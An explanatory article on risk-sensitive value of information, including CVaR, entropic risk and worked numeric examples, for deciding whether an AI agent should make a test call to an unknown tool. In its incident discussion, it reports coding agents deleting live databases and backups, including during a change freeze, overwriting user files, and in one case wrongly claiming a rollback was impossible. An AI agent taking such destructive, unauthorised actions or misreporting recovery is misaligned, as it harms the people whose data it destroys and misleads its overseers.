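# Risk-sensitive value of information for deciding whether to run an exploratory action

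## What is an agent deciding when it considers testing an unknown tool?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it decides. Companies use it to judge whether a market survey is worth the fee, and health economists use it to judge whether a new treatment needs another trial. The same reasoning applies when a software agent, such as a language model that runs commands on a computer, encounters a tool whose effects it does not know. The agent can call the tool in some limited way, mainly to learn what it does. Such a call is an exploratory action, or test call, and it can itself do damage. An ordinary calculation uses the average damage, while a risk-sensitive one gives extra weight to the worst cases.

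An agent considering an unknown tool has three options. It can leave the tool alone and take a fallback it knows to be safe, use the tool immediately for the real task, or make a test call and then choose between the tool and the fallback based on the result. Testing is therefore a plan, and its value depends on what the agent would do after each possible result.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran a command to compare database layouts on 28 July 2026 and gave it the address of a live database instead of a disposable one. The command dropped all 22 tables. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article in the Russian security press, that backups restored only part of the data. Both accounts trace back to the developer's own Reddit post.

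### A worked example

Suppose the agent puts the probability that the tool is harmful at p = 0.10. If the tool is sound, full use brings a gain of g = 10, and a test call brings no gain or harm. If the tool is harmful, full use does harm of H = 100, and a test call does harm of h = 20. The fallback has a value of 0. Gains and harms are measured in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of work.

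Using the tool outright then averages

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

which is slightly worse than the fallback. An agent with no means of learning more should leave the tool alone, even though nine times out of ten it thereby gives up a gain of 10.

Suppose someone who knows the tool tells the agent, for free, whether it is sound. The agent would use a sound tool and decline a harmful one, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Without this information, it would take the fallback and receive 0, so free, perfect information is worth 9.

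A test call that always exposes a harmful tool gives the agent the same knowledge, but the call itself causes a loss of 20 if the tool is harmful. That happens one time in ten, so the test causes an average loss of 2, and the plan's average value is 9 − 2 = 7.

Real tests miss things. A command that deletes old files will look innocent in a folder that has none. So suppose that in 20% of the cases where the tool is harmful the test passes silently, meaning that nothing goes wrong during the call and the agent sees nothing amiss. A sound tool always passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, gives the chance of harm that remains after a pass. The agent will see a pass with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Of that 0.92, only 0.02 comes from harmful tools, so

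P(harmful | pass) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.022.

A pass cuts the chance of harm from 10% to about 2.2%. At that level the tool is worth using, because its average payoff is then about 7.6. If the test fails, the agent knows that the tool is harmful and falls back. The whole plan can end in three ways:

| What happens | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is sound, passes, and the agent uses it | 0.90 | +10 | +9.0 |
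| The tool is harmful, the test exposes it, and the agent falls back | 0.08 | −20 | −1.6 |
| The tool is harmful, passes silently, and the agent uses it | 0.02 | −100 | −2.0 |
| All cases | 1.00 | | +5.4 |

The imperfect test is worth 5.4, compared with 7 for the test that never misses. The 5.4 assumes that the test call does no damage when it misses a harm, which is a reading of "silently" that favours the test. If the call does its 20 of damage every time and the agent fails to notice in a fifth of the cases, the average drops to 5.0.

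The test helps because its result can change what the agent does. Using the tool outright beats the fallback whenever the probability of harm is below g / (g + H), which is 10/110, or about 9.1%. The agent starts at 10%, just above this threshold. A pass lowers the probability to 2.2% and a failure raises it to 100%, so the two results lead to different actions. A test would be worth nothing if every possible result left the probability on the same side of 9.1%. With a miss rate m, the test plan averages 7 − 8m, so it becomes worse than leaving the tool alone once m exceeds 87.5%.

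### The general formulas

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out this kind of calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it further in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Before making an observation, they find the best action after each possible result and average the payoffs. In the formulas below, s is the true state of the tool, a is the action the agent finally takes, u(a, s) is the resulting payoff, and E is the average under the agent's current beliefs.

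Value of perfect information = E[ maxₐ u(a, s) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ]

The two terms differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. In the left-hand term, the agent learns the state before picking the best action for it, while in the right-hand term it has to pick one action for all states. In the example, the left-hand term is 9. The right-hand term is 0 because the fallback is the best the agent can do without knowing the state.

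Sample information is what an agent gets from an imperfect observation x, such as one test call. The agent cannot choose the best action for the true state, only the best action for its revised beliefs:

Value of sample information = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | x ] ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ]

For the imperfect test this comes to 0.92 × 7.6 + 0.08 × 0 − 0, or 7.0. (It is a coincidence that the test that never misses also nets 7.) The formula treats the observation as free, so the agent still has to subtract the harm that the test call does on average:

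Net value of a test call = value of sample information − average harm of the call = 7.0 − 1.6 = 5.4

Sample information is never worth more than perfect information, so an agent can reject any test call whose average harm exceeds 9, the value of perfect information in this example, without estimating how accurate the test is. For an agent that maximises its average payoff, free information never has negative value, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This result is associated with the statistician I. J. Good. A test call can have negative net value, because ignoring the result does not undo the harm caused by the call.

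The value of perfect information also depends on how close the agent is to indifference between the tool and the fallback. In the running example, it equals the smaller of pH and (1 − p)g. If p were 0.01, the agent would use the tool anyway and average 8.9, so certainty would add only 1. If p were 0.5, the agent would use the fallback, and certainty would add 5 by letting it use the tool in the half of cases where the tool is sound. The value peaks at about 9.1 when p is at the 9.1% threshold, where the agent is indifferent. The running example, with p = 0.10, is close to this peak, so it makes testing look more valuable than it would be for most tools an agent will meet.

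### Where a tool call departs from the textbook

The standard classroom example of value of information is an oil company that can pay for a seismic survey before it drills. The survey has a fixed price and doesn't affect the oil, and geologists can estimate the odds from long records. A test call on an unknown tool, by contrast, can itself do harm, the harm may be irreversible, and the agent has to rely on its own guesses for the probabilities.

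The July 2026 case illustrates a harmful observation, because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, looks like a way to gather information. It belongs to Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases, and reports the differences between two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which it rebuilds the structure from its history. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the toolmaker's blog, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without prompting the user first. In this case, the live database was used as the shadow database, so the command destroyed the database it was supposed to inspect.

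A survey fee is due whatever the survey finds, but a test call does harm only if the tool is harmful, and often that harm is what reveals the problem. A flat fee of 1.6 and an 8% chance of losing 20 have the same average loss, but in the bad case the test call loses 20 rather than 1.6.

Some observations carry no such risk, and they ought to come first. Prisma's documentation page *About the shadow database* warns that using the same address for the main and the shadow database might delete all the data. Reading such a page is an exploratory action with h = 0. If an unknown tool's documentation exposed harm as reliably as the imperfect test does, missing one harmful tool in five, reading it would be worth 7.0, minus the value of the time spent reading, compared with 5.4 for the test. Antipov lists precautions that shrink h when the agent does call the tool: separate test databases, read-only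 access by default and dry runs. Some of these shrink H too. Madden goes further and argues that the fault in such cases lies mainly with tools that offer the destructive action at all. He is promoting a new version of his company's product that omits those commands, but his argument doesn't depend on the product. An agent has less need of a good estimate of p when none of the actions available to it can cause a harm of 100.

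Irreversibility is harder to put into a single number. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes a case from July 2025 in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist gives the file the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before until only the last remained. No later success could bring those files back. An agent might earn back a loss of 100 over its next ten tasks, but a loss that ends the project also removes the value of those tasks, and H has to include that value.

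An agent may also be wrong about which kind of loss it faces. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) covers the best-known case, in which an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent's output stated that no rollback was possible, but the customer, Jason Lemkin, tried one and it worked, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and recent backups with one call. The cloud provider first said the data was gone, but Tom's Hardware later reported that the provider had restored it, apparently in full.

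This uncertainty about recovery can change the decision. Suppose the agent in the running example believed it had an even chance of recovering from the damage of full use, and that recovery would cut the harm from 100 to 20. The average H would then be 60, and outright use would average 9 − 6 = +3 instead of −1. Outright use has a positive average whenever the average H is below 90. Testing first would still be better, at 6.2, but an agent with no test available would now use the tool. An agent that is too hopeful about backups will use it when it should not. The four incidents don't show how likely recovery is, because they came to light through something dramatic happening, and no one has counted the calls that went well or the losses that nobody posted about.

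An insurer can take the probability p from its records, but an agent that meets a tool for the first time has to guess it from the tool's name, its description and what it knows of similar tools. In the PocketOS case, the founder asked the agent to explain the deletion and published its reply. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent said it had guessed that its call would affect only a test environment, and had not read the provider's documentation on the point. A language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what produced the action, but this one fits the facts of the call. In the terms used here, it describes an agent that acted as if p were close to zero when it could have made a free observation by reading the documentation.

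Errors in p can change whether the test is worth running. With the other numbers unchanged, the imperfect test averages 10 − 46p, which is 5.4 at the assumed 10%, zero at about 21.7%, and −1.5 at 25%. An agent that says 10% when the true frequency among such tools is 25% will keep running tests it should decline, even though each calculation will look correct. Whether language models are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, is an empirical question.

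The tool either is harmful or is not, so the 10% for p describes the agent's ignorance. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the facts and which observation can reduce. A test call can reduce only this kind of uncertainty, not chance in the world itself. If a tool were perfectly understood but did damage at random on one call in ten, using it outright would have the same odds, 90% to 10%, and the same average of −1. But a successful test call would leave the chance of harm on the next call at exactly 10%, so the agent would learn nothing and would lose an average of 2 by testing.

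### When the agent will use the tool many times

So far the agent has had one task. If it expects to use the tool N times later, it makes the test call once and collects the gain from a sound tool N times. The test that never misses then averages 9N − 2, which is 7 for a single use and 88 for ten. This repeated gain from a single test is the usual argument for early exploration.

The argument is correct, but it compares the test only with the fallback, which may no longer be the best alternative. That depends largely on whether the agent would notice the damage from full use. If it would, it can use the tool without testing it and stop after the first disaster. That plan averages 9N − 10, since a harmful tool loses 100 once and a sound one gains 10 every time. The imperfect test, with the same stopping rule, averages 9N − 3.6. If the damage goes unnoticed and recurs with every use, as it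 might with a tool that slowly corrupts records, using the tool without testing averages −N and the imperfect test averages 7N − 1.6.

| Plan | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage noticed: outright use | −1 | 8 | 80 |
| Damage noticed: imperfect test first | 5.4 | 14.4 | 86.4 |
| Damage unnoticed: outright use | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Damage unnoticed: imperfect test first | 5.4 | 12.4 | 68.4 |

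When the agent can see the damage, the test adds 5.4 for a single use and 6.4 for any larger number of uses. The total value keeps rising with the number of uses, N, but that increase comes from the tool rather than the test. With two or more uses, using the tool without testing it first is better on average than the fallback, because the first full use also works as a test, though it risks more damage. When the damage stays hidden, the agent learns nothing from the first use, so the fallback remains the best alternative to testing, and the value of testing grows with N.

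The agent also has to guess N, and it can easily guess too high. A later use counts toward N only if the tool has not changed since the test and the agent still has the result. An agent that starts each session without a record of the last one will have to repeat the test to learn the same thing.

A large N also makes an agent that looks only at averages tolerant of very damaging tests. If the test call in the hidden-damage case did harm of 800 instead of 20, the plan with ten later uses would still average 70 − 0.08 × 800 = 6, so the agent would run the test and accept an 8% chance of losing 800. The same issue appears on a smaller scale at N = 1, where the average of 5.4 comes from a 90% chance of gaining 10, an 8% chance of losing 20 and a 2% chance of losing 100. A guaranteed gain of 5.4 has the same average with no chance of a loss. The two differ in tail risk, which is the risk from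 rare and very bad outcomes. An agent that cares about tail risk needs an objective that accounts for it, such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages only over the worst fraction of outcomes.

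## How does concern for the worst outcomes change the answer?

Designers can make an agent refuse a gamble such as the 8% chance of losing 800 by replacing the average with a risk measure. A risk measure turns a plan's possible payoffs and their probabilities into one score, with extra weight on the bad payoffs. The agent still picks the plan with the highest score. One such measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), has become a gold standard in banking regulation, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. It is also common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

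### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level α is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, it is the ordinary average. At α = 0.05, the agent judges a plan only by its worst 5% of outcomes. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst payoff the plan can produce.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that this number is the solution of a simple optimisation problem. They write about investors' losses, and their level β corresponds to 1 − α here. For payoffs, the formula is

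CVaR_α(Z) = max over z of { z − E[(z − Z)⁺] / α }

Here Z is the uncertain payoff and z is a trial cut-off. The term (z − Z)⁺ is the shortfall below the cut-off, or zero if Z is above z. The best cut-off is the value-at-risk, the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes.

The test call that never misses ends in +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.5 the best cut-off is 10, the average shortfall below it is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and CVaR is 10 − 3/0.5 = 4. Averaging the worst half of the outcomes directly gives the same answer. That half consists of the 10% that lose 20 and another 40% that gain 10, so its average is (0.1 × (−20) + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 4. This calculation splits the block of +10 outcomes, because only part of it falls in the worst half. The 1999 paper assumed smooth distributions, which have no such blocks, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general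 loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the definition to cover them.

Value-at-risk alone would be a poor guide for a tool call. At the 5% level, it is −20 for both the imperfect test and the test that never misses, because the imperfect test's disasters make up only 2% of outcomes and so fall beyond the 5% cutoff. It would still be −20 if the loss from a missed harm were 100,000 instead of 100. CVaR at the 5% level distinguishes the two tests, since it is −20 for the test that never misses and −52 for the imperfect one.

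Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For payoffs, they are:

- Monotonicity: a plan that pays at least as much as another in every case scores at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount to every payoff raises the score by that amount.
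- Positive homogeneity: doubling every payoff doubles the score.
- Superadditivity: two plans together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores. (For losses the inequality runs the other way and the name is subadditivity.)

CVaR has all four. Value-at-risk lacks the last one, which matters for an agent that makes many calls. Suppose each of two independent tools has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise changes nothing. At the 5% level, each has a value-at-risk of 0, so an agent that checks them one at a time sees no risk. The chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the pair has a value-at-risk of −100. CVaR gives each tool −80 and the pair about −103, which is better than the −160 from adding the separate scores.

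### When a cautious agent still tests

To score a test call at a level α above p, note that the worst fraction α then contains all the harmful cases. They take up p of it, and sound cases fill the remaining α − p. For the test that never misses,

CVaR_α = [ −p h + (α − p) g ] / α = g − p(g + h)/α

With the example's numbers this is 10 − 3/α. The fallback scores 0 at every α, so the agent should test only if

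α > p(1 + h/g)

which is 0.1 × (1 + 20/10) = 0.3. An agent that averages over its worst 40% of outcomes will run this test, and one that averages over its worst 25% will not. The rule depends on the probability of harm and on the ratio of the test's harm to the tool's gain. Halving h lowers the threshold to 0.2.

The imperfect test has a third outcome, which occurs in 2% of cases, where a harmful tool passes and does its full damage. With a miss rate m, the average loss in a harmful case is (1 − m)h + mH, or 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. Replacing h with 36 gives a score of 10 − 4.6/α and a threshold of 0.46. If the test call also does 20 of damage when it misses the harm, the threshold rises to 0.5.

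| α | Fallback | Outright use | Test that never misses | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 7 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −12 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −26.7 | 0 | −5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −100 | −20 | −36 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −100 | −20 | −52 |

Judged by averages, the imperfect test looked slightly worse than the perfect one, at 5.4 against 7. At α = 0.5, the imperfect test has lost most of its value, while the perfect test retains more than half. Missed harms account for most of the difference, so a cautious agent gains more from a more reliable test than the difference in averages implies. Reading documentation that exposes harm in four cases out of five, at no cost, has a threshold of 0.30 because the agent can still suffer the harm it fails to expose.

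The agent calculates these scores for the whole plan before running the test. If it recalculates after the test passes, it may reach a different conclusion, which is a failure of time consistency.

### Why more uses do not always help

Averages favour early testing when the agent expects to use the tool many times. CVaR limits this effect. With N later uses, the gain from a sound tool becomes Ng and the threshold for the test that never misses becomes

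α > p(1 + h/(Ng))

As N grows, the right-hand side falls towards p but never reaches it.

| Later uses | Test that never misses | Imperfect test, damage noticed | Imperfect test, damage unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The last column stays high because unnoticed damage also grows with N. Each use adds to both the reward from a sound tool and the loss from a harmful one that passed the test, so the threshold approaches p(1 + mH/g) as N grows.

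With ten later uses and hidden damage, the test that does harm of 800 beats the fallback under CVaR only if α is above 0.94, so even a slightly cautious agent declines this test too.

An agent with α at or below p refuses the test however useful the tool would be, because the worst fraction α then consists entirely of harmful cases and the size of the gain doesn't affect the score. With p = 0.10 and α = 0.10, the test scores −20 and the fallback 0, even if a sound tool would save the agent's owner a thousand hours a year. This seems too timid, and many people would not call it reasonable caution.

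The refusal depends on the assumption that the fallback is perfectly safe. Any plan with a possible loss has a bad tail, and the example compares that tail with a sure 0. Declining is often dangerous too. Suppose the unknown tool is a patch for a server with a security hole. Leaving the hole open carries a 20% chance of losing 50. A sound patch closes the hole and brings the usual gain of 10. If the patch is harmful, the agent loses 20 by running the test that never misses, and the hole stays open.

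The fallback now scores −50 at every α up to 0.2. The test plan ends at −70 in 2% of cases, −20 in 8% and +10 in 90%, so at α = 0.10 it scores −30 and the agent tests. The agent keeps testing at any α above about 0.033, a third of p. Below that, it declines because the test plan's score depends mainly on the 2% of cases in which both losses occur. A designer who sets the payoff of declining to 0 out of habit, when the task is urgent, will therefore build an agent that declines too often. The agent needs an estimate of what happens if it does nothing, including the bad cases.

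### CVaR as a margin for error in p

CVaR has an equivalent form that says nothing explicit about tails. It is the lowest average payoff that an imaginary adversary can produce by changing the probabilities, if the adversary may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α:

CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The factor ξ multiplies each outcome's probability, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call 1/α a "perturbation budget". At α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double a probability. For the test that never misses, it doubles the chance of harm from 10% to 20%, leaving 80% for the sound case. The average becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, the same as before.

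In the running example, an agent that uses CVaR at a level α above p makes the same choices as a risk-neutral agent that takes the probability of harm to be p/α. The test that never misses has an average value of 10 − 30p, so it breaks even at p = 1/3. With a stated probability of 10%, the CVaR agent reaches that point at α = 0.3. The imperfect test breaks even at about 21.7%, which corresponds to α = 0.46.

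This helps with the earlier error in which an agent estimates p at 10% for a class of tools when the true frequency is 25%. Using CVaR with α = 0.4 and its mistaken 10%, the agent would calculate 10 − 4.6/0.4 = −1.5 for the imperfect test and decline to run it. That result equals the test's true average, so the agent's caution would exactly offset its overconfidence.

The margin is multiplicative, so it gives little protection when the agent's estimate is far too low. At α = 0.4, a stated probability of 0.1% becomes 0.25%. No moderate α would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent apparently took p to be close to zero. An outcome with a stated probability of zero stays at zero whatever α is. The reweighting also does not change the payoffs, so it gives no protection to an agent that puts H at 100 when it is 10,000.

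When α is below p, the adversary can make harm certain and also make the test less reliable. At α = 0.05, it can multiply probabilities by up to 20. It raises the 2% chance of an undetected disaster to 40% and assigns the other 60% to detected harm. The imperfect test then scores 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × (−20) = −52. In effect, the agent assumes that the tool is harmful and that the test misses 40% of harms instead of 20%.

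*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this equivalence for problems with many steps. The adversary can change the probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along any path may not exceed 1/α. With α = 0.25 and two steps, it could double the chance of trouble at both steps or quadruple it at one. This makes the agent less pessimistic than one that expects the worst at every step, because an adversary that reaches the limit early can't make later trouble more likely.

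Chow and colleagues also tested whether planning for the worst outcomes protects against errors in the map. A simulated vehicle had to cross a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. They used the original map to make a risk-neutral plan (α = 1) and a cautious plan (α = 0.11), then ran each 400 times on maps where each obstacle had an even chance of shifting by one cell. The risk-neutral plan failed more than 120 times and the cautious plan 5 times. In successful runs, the cautious plan's cost was about 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

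That is a good tradeoff, but it comes from one simulated map on which a slightly longer route avoided most of the danger. An agent with an unknown tool may not have such a short detour. Hau and colleagues later found a flaw in the planning algorithm, but it affects the search for the best plan, not the CVaR of a plan already fixed.

### Other ways to be cautious

Designers can make an objective cautious in several other ways, which give different results on the same two tests. The weighted sum in the table uses CVaR at α = 0.05.

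| Objective | Accepts the test that never misses if | Accepts the imperfect test if | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | always (7) | always (5.4) | how far payoffs spread |
| CVaR at level α | α > 0.30 | α > 0.46 | payoffs better than the worst fraction α |
| Entropic risk, parameter λ | λ < 0.093 | λ < 0.020 | no outcome, but large gains count for little |
| (1 − w) × average + w × CVaR | w < 0.26 | w < 0.094 | the order of outcomes within the worst 5% |
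| Cap ε on the chance of any loss | ε ≥ 0.10 | ε ≥ 0.10 | the size of the loss |
| Worst case | never (−20) | never (−100) | all probabilities |

The entropic risk measure comes from an agent with exponential utility. Its score is the sure payoff that such an agent would consider as good as the gamble:

−(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λZ)]

For small λ, this is close to the average minus λ/2 times the variance. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) gives this expansion with the opposite sign for the parameter. The approximation is poor for a test call. The test that never misses has an average of 7 and a variance of 81, so the approximate limit is λ = 0.17, almost twice the true limit of 0.093. Variance counts deviations above and below the average equally, so it doesn't reflect how lopsided the payoffs are.

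The entropic measure is very sensitive to rare disasters because it weights each outcome Z by exp(−λZ). At λ = 0.05, it scores the test that never misses at 4.0, the same as CVaR does at α = 0.5. The imperfect test, however, has a 2% chance of losing 100, and the entropic measure weights that loss by about 148. This lowers the test's score to −26.3, so an agent using the entropic measure refuses it. An agent using CVaR scores the same test at 0.8 and runs it.

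The entropic measure also lacks positive homogeneity, so λ has a unit. A limit of 0.093 per dollar becomes 0.00093 when outcomes are measured in cents. The advantage is that an agent with a fixed λ becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, whereas a CVaR agent treats a test with h = 20 and g = 10 the same as one with h = 20 million and g = 10 million. But an agent must convert λ before using it on a task measured in customer records instead of hours.

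Like CVaR, the entropic measure can make an agent refuse a test however large the gain. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so this happens when λ is at least ln(1/p)/h, about 0.115 in the example. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply the measure only to epistemic uncertainty. They average the payoff under each possible model of the world, then penalise the spread of those averages. All the uncertainty about harm in the running example is epistemic, so the result is the same. For a well-understood tool that fails at random on one call in ten, their version would add no penalty.

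A weighted sum of the average and CVaR avoids the blanket refusal. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) mention portfolio studies that balance the two, and others that maximise the return subject to a limit on CVaR. In the example, the agent runs the test that never misses only if the weight w on CVaR is below 0.26. With ten later uses, the average rises to 88 and CVaR stays at −20, so the agent accepts any w below 0.81. For any w below 1, the agent will accept the test if there are enough later uses. The damaging tests could also become acceptable again, but a small weight on CVaR is enough to stop them. The test with harm of 800 averages +6 and has a CVaR of −880, so the agent refuses it if w is above 0.007. The mixture is still coherent, but the designer must justify two numbers instead of one.

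A cap on the probability of harm, such as "no more than a 5% chance of damage", is the easiest rule to explain to a user because it needs no risk theory. But the probability of harm is 10% for the test that never misses, the imperfect test and outright use, although their worst losses are 20, 100 and 100. An agent that maximises its average within the cap would still choose correctly among these three at ε = 0.10, since the average breaks the tie. Counting only losses above 50 as harm gives more useful figures of 0%, 2% and 10%, but the cap would then treat a loss of 51 the same as the loss of the whole database.

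The worst-case rule rejects every test call that could do harm whenever the fallback is safe, even a call with a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting one temporary file. This makes sense only for actions the designers would want to forbid outright, and a permission setting that blocks those calls works better than a calculation.

### How to justify a value of α

Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the customary levels in finance, which correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. None of these α values exceeds the example's p, so an agent using any of them would refuse the test call. With h/g = 2, an agent using α = 0.05 would run the perfect test only on tools with less than a 1.7% chance of harm. Investors chose these levels for portfolios whose ordinary fluctuations they can estimate from long records, so the convention gives an agent facing a new tool no reason to use them.

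Human behaviour is another possible source. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, estimated α for 792 people who had made two linked choices on each of 200 trials, for rewards whose probabilities drifted. A model with risk aversion fitted 40% of the participants better than a model based on averages, and many of those people had an α below 0.2. Someone that cautious would refuse both tests in the running example. However, the participants were playing for small rewards and could not destroy anything. The estimates describe how some people react to uncertainty and don't show that an agent should react the same way on their behalf.

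An owner can also infer α from a judgment about a simpler case. Under the threshold rule, an agent is indifferent about a test that never misses when α = p(1 + h/g). Suppose a database owner would just accept a 1% chance of losing 20 hours of work for the chance to save 1 hour. The implied α is 0.01 × 21 = 0.21. To check this value, the owner can consider a 5% chance of losing 20 hours, which they should accept at α = 0.21 in return for a gain of 6.25 hours. If they would insist on 15 hours, the implied α is about 0.12, and no single level of CVaR describes what they want. *Spectral measures of risk* offers a larger family of coherent measures, in which any rational investor's attitude to risk corresponds to one member. It replaces the single cut-off at α with a schedule of weights, from the worst outcomes to the best. The weighted sum of the average and CVaR is a simple case. More questions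 would determine the owner's schedule, but few owners would have the patience to answer them.

The margin for error is probably the most defensible basis for choosing α, because an owner can check it against records. If 25% of the tools to which an agent assigns a 10% chance of harm turn out to be harmful, α = 0.4 corrects the error. As the agent's estimates improve, this reason for caution weakens and α can rise towards 1. An owner who also dislikes large losses for their own sake needs a lower α, and the two adjustments multiply. For example, doubling p to correct for errors and applying a level of 0.5 for dislike of losses gives α = 0.25, at which the agent refuses even the test that never misses.

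Using any of these methods also requires deciding what α applies to. Suppose an agent will meet 100 unrelated tools, each with the example's numbers, and has a test that never misses. If it judges each call separately at α = 0.05, every test scores −20 and it refuses all of them. If it judges the 100 tests as one plan, the average is 700 and CVaR at the same level is about +500, because it is very unlikely that many more than ten of the tools will be harmful. A cautious agent should then test every tool. This result depends on the tools being independent, but an agent's errors about them are usually correlated. If the same blind spot leads it to estimate a 10% chance of harm for all 100 tools when the true chance is 40%, the 100 tests together lose 200 on average.

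## Does risk aversion make information worth more or less, and can the value fall below zero?

The plans scored so far included the harm that a test call can do. To isolate the effect of caution on the value of information, suppose again that someone who knows the tool offers to tell the agent, for free, whether it is sound. If the agent scores plans by CVaR, the value of this information is also the highest price the agent would pay for it, because subtracting a fixed amount from every payoff lowers the score by that amount.

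### Caution can push the value up or down

An informed agent uses a sound tool and declines a harmful one, so it ends with g or with 0. For α above p, this plan scores (1 − p/α)g. Without the information, the agent takes the better of the fallback, at 0, and outright use, at g − p(g + H)/α. The value of free perfect information is therefore

the smaller of pH/α and (1 − p/α)g

and it is zero when α is at or below p. This is the risk-neutral formula with p/α in place of p. For g = 10 and H = 100 it gives:

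| α | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.11 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ because of what the agent would do without the information. With p = 0.05, a risk-neutral agent would use the tool without asking, since doing so averages +4.5. With the information, it avoids a loss of 100 in one case out of twenty, which is worth 5. A more cautious agent gives that loss more weight, so the information is worth more to it, up to 9.1 at α = 0.55, where using the tool without asking scores exactly 0. Below that level, the uninformed agent declines the tool and has no loss to avoid. It can then use the information only to gain 10 from a sound tool, and that gain counts for less as α falls. The value drops to 5 at α = 0.10 and to 0 at α = 0.05.

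With p = 0.10, the agent declines the tool from the start, so more caution only lowers the value of information. With p = 0.01, the value rises ninefold before it starts to fall. An agent that mostly meets fairly safe tools will therefore look more things up when its owner lowers α, at least until α gets close to p.

The value of a test call that never misses follows the same curve, minus the weighted harm of the call, ph/α. With p = 0.05 and h = 20, the net value is 4 at α = 1 and 7.3 at α = 0.55, and it reaches zero at α = 0.15.

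Economists have found the same dependence under expected utility, where a curved utility function makes the decision maker risk-averse. Bakır (2025), in *On the Value of the Tail Event Information*, credits a 1985 note by Mehrez with showing that a risk-neutral decision maker pays more for perfect information than a risk-averse one when the uninformed choice is to reject the gamble. Abbas and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information in Two-Action Decision Problems*, found that the more risk-averse of two decision makers values information less if both would reject an uncertain investment uninformed, but values perfect information more if both would accept it.

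Under the entropic measure, which comes from exponential utility, the value of information first rises and then falls as risk aversion λ increases. With p = 0.05, free perfect information is worth 5 when λ is close to zero, about 9.5 at λ = 0.011, where the uninformed agent switches to the fallback, and 3.0 at λ = 1. The peak is close to the point of indifference. Bakır cites a 2008 paper by Delquié that found the maximum at indifference for certain kinds of information.

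When information is partial, greater risk aversion does not always make it more valuable to a decision maker who would accept the investment without it. Abbas and colleagues found this for "partition information", which reveals only that the outcome lies in some range. Suppose a tool gains 10 with probability 0.89, loses 5 with probability 0.10 and loses 100 with probability 0.01, and a free check reveals only whether the loss of 5 will occur. The check is worth 0.50 to a risk-neutral agent, 0.58 to an entropic agent with λ = 0.02, and 0.56 to a more risk-averse one with λ = 0.03. All three would use the tool without the check. The value is lower at λ = 0.03 because that agent worries mainly about the loss of 100, which the check does not detect.

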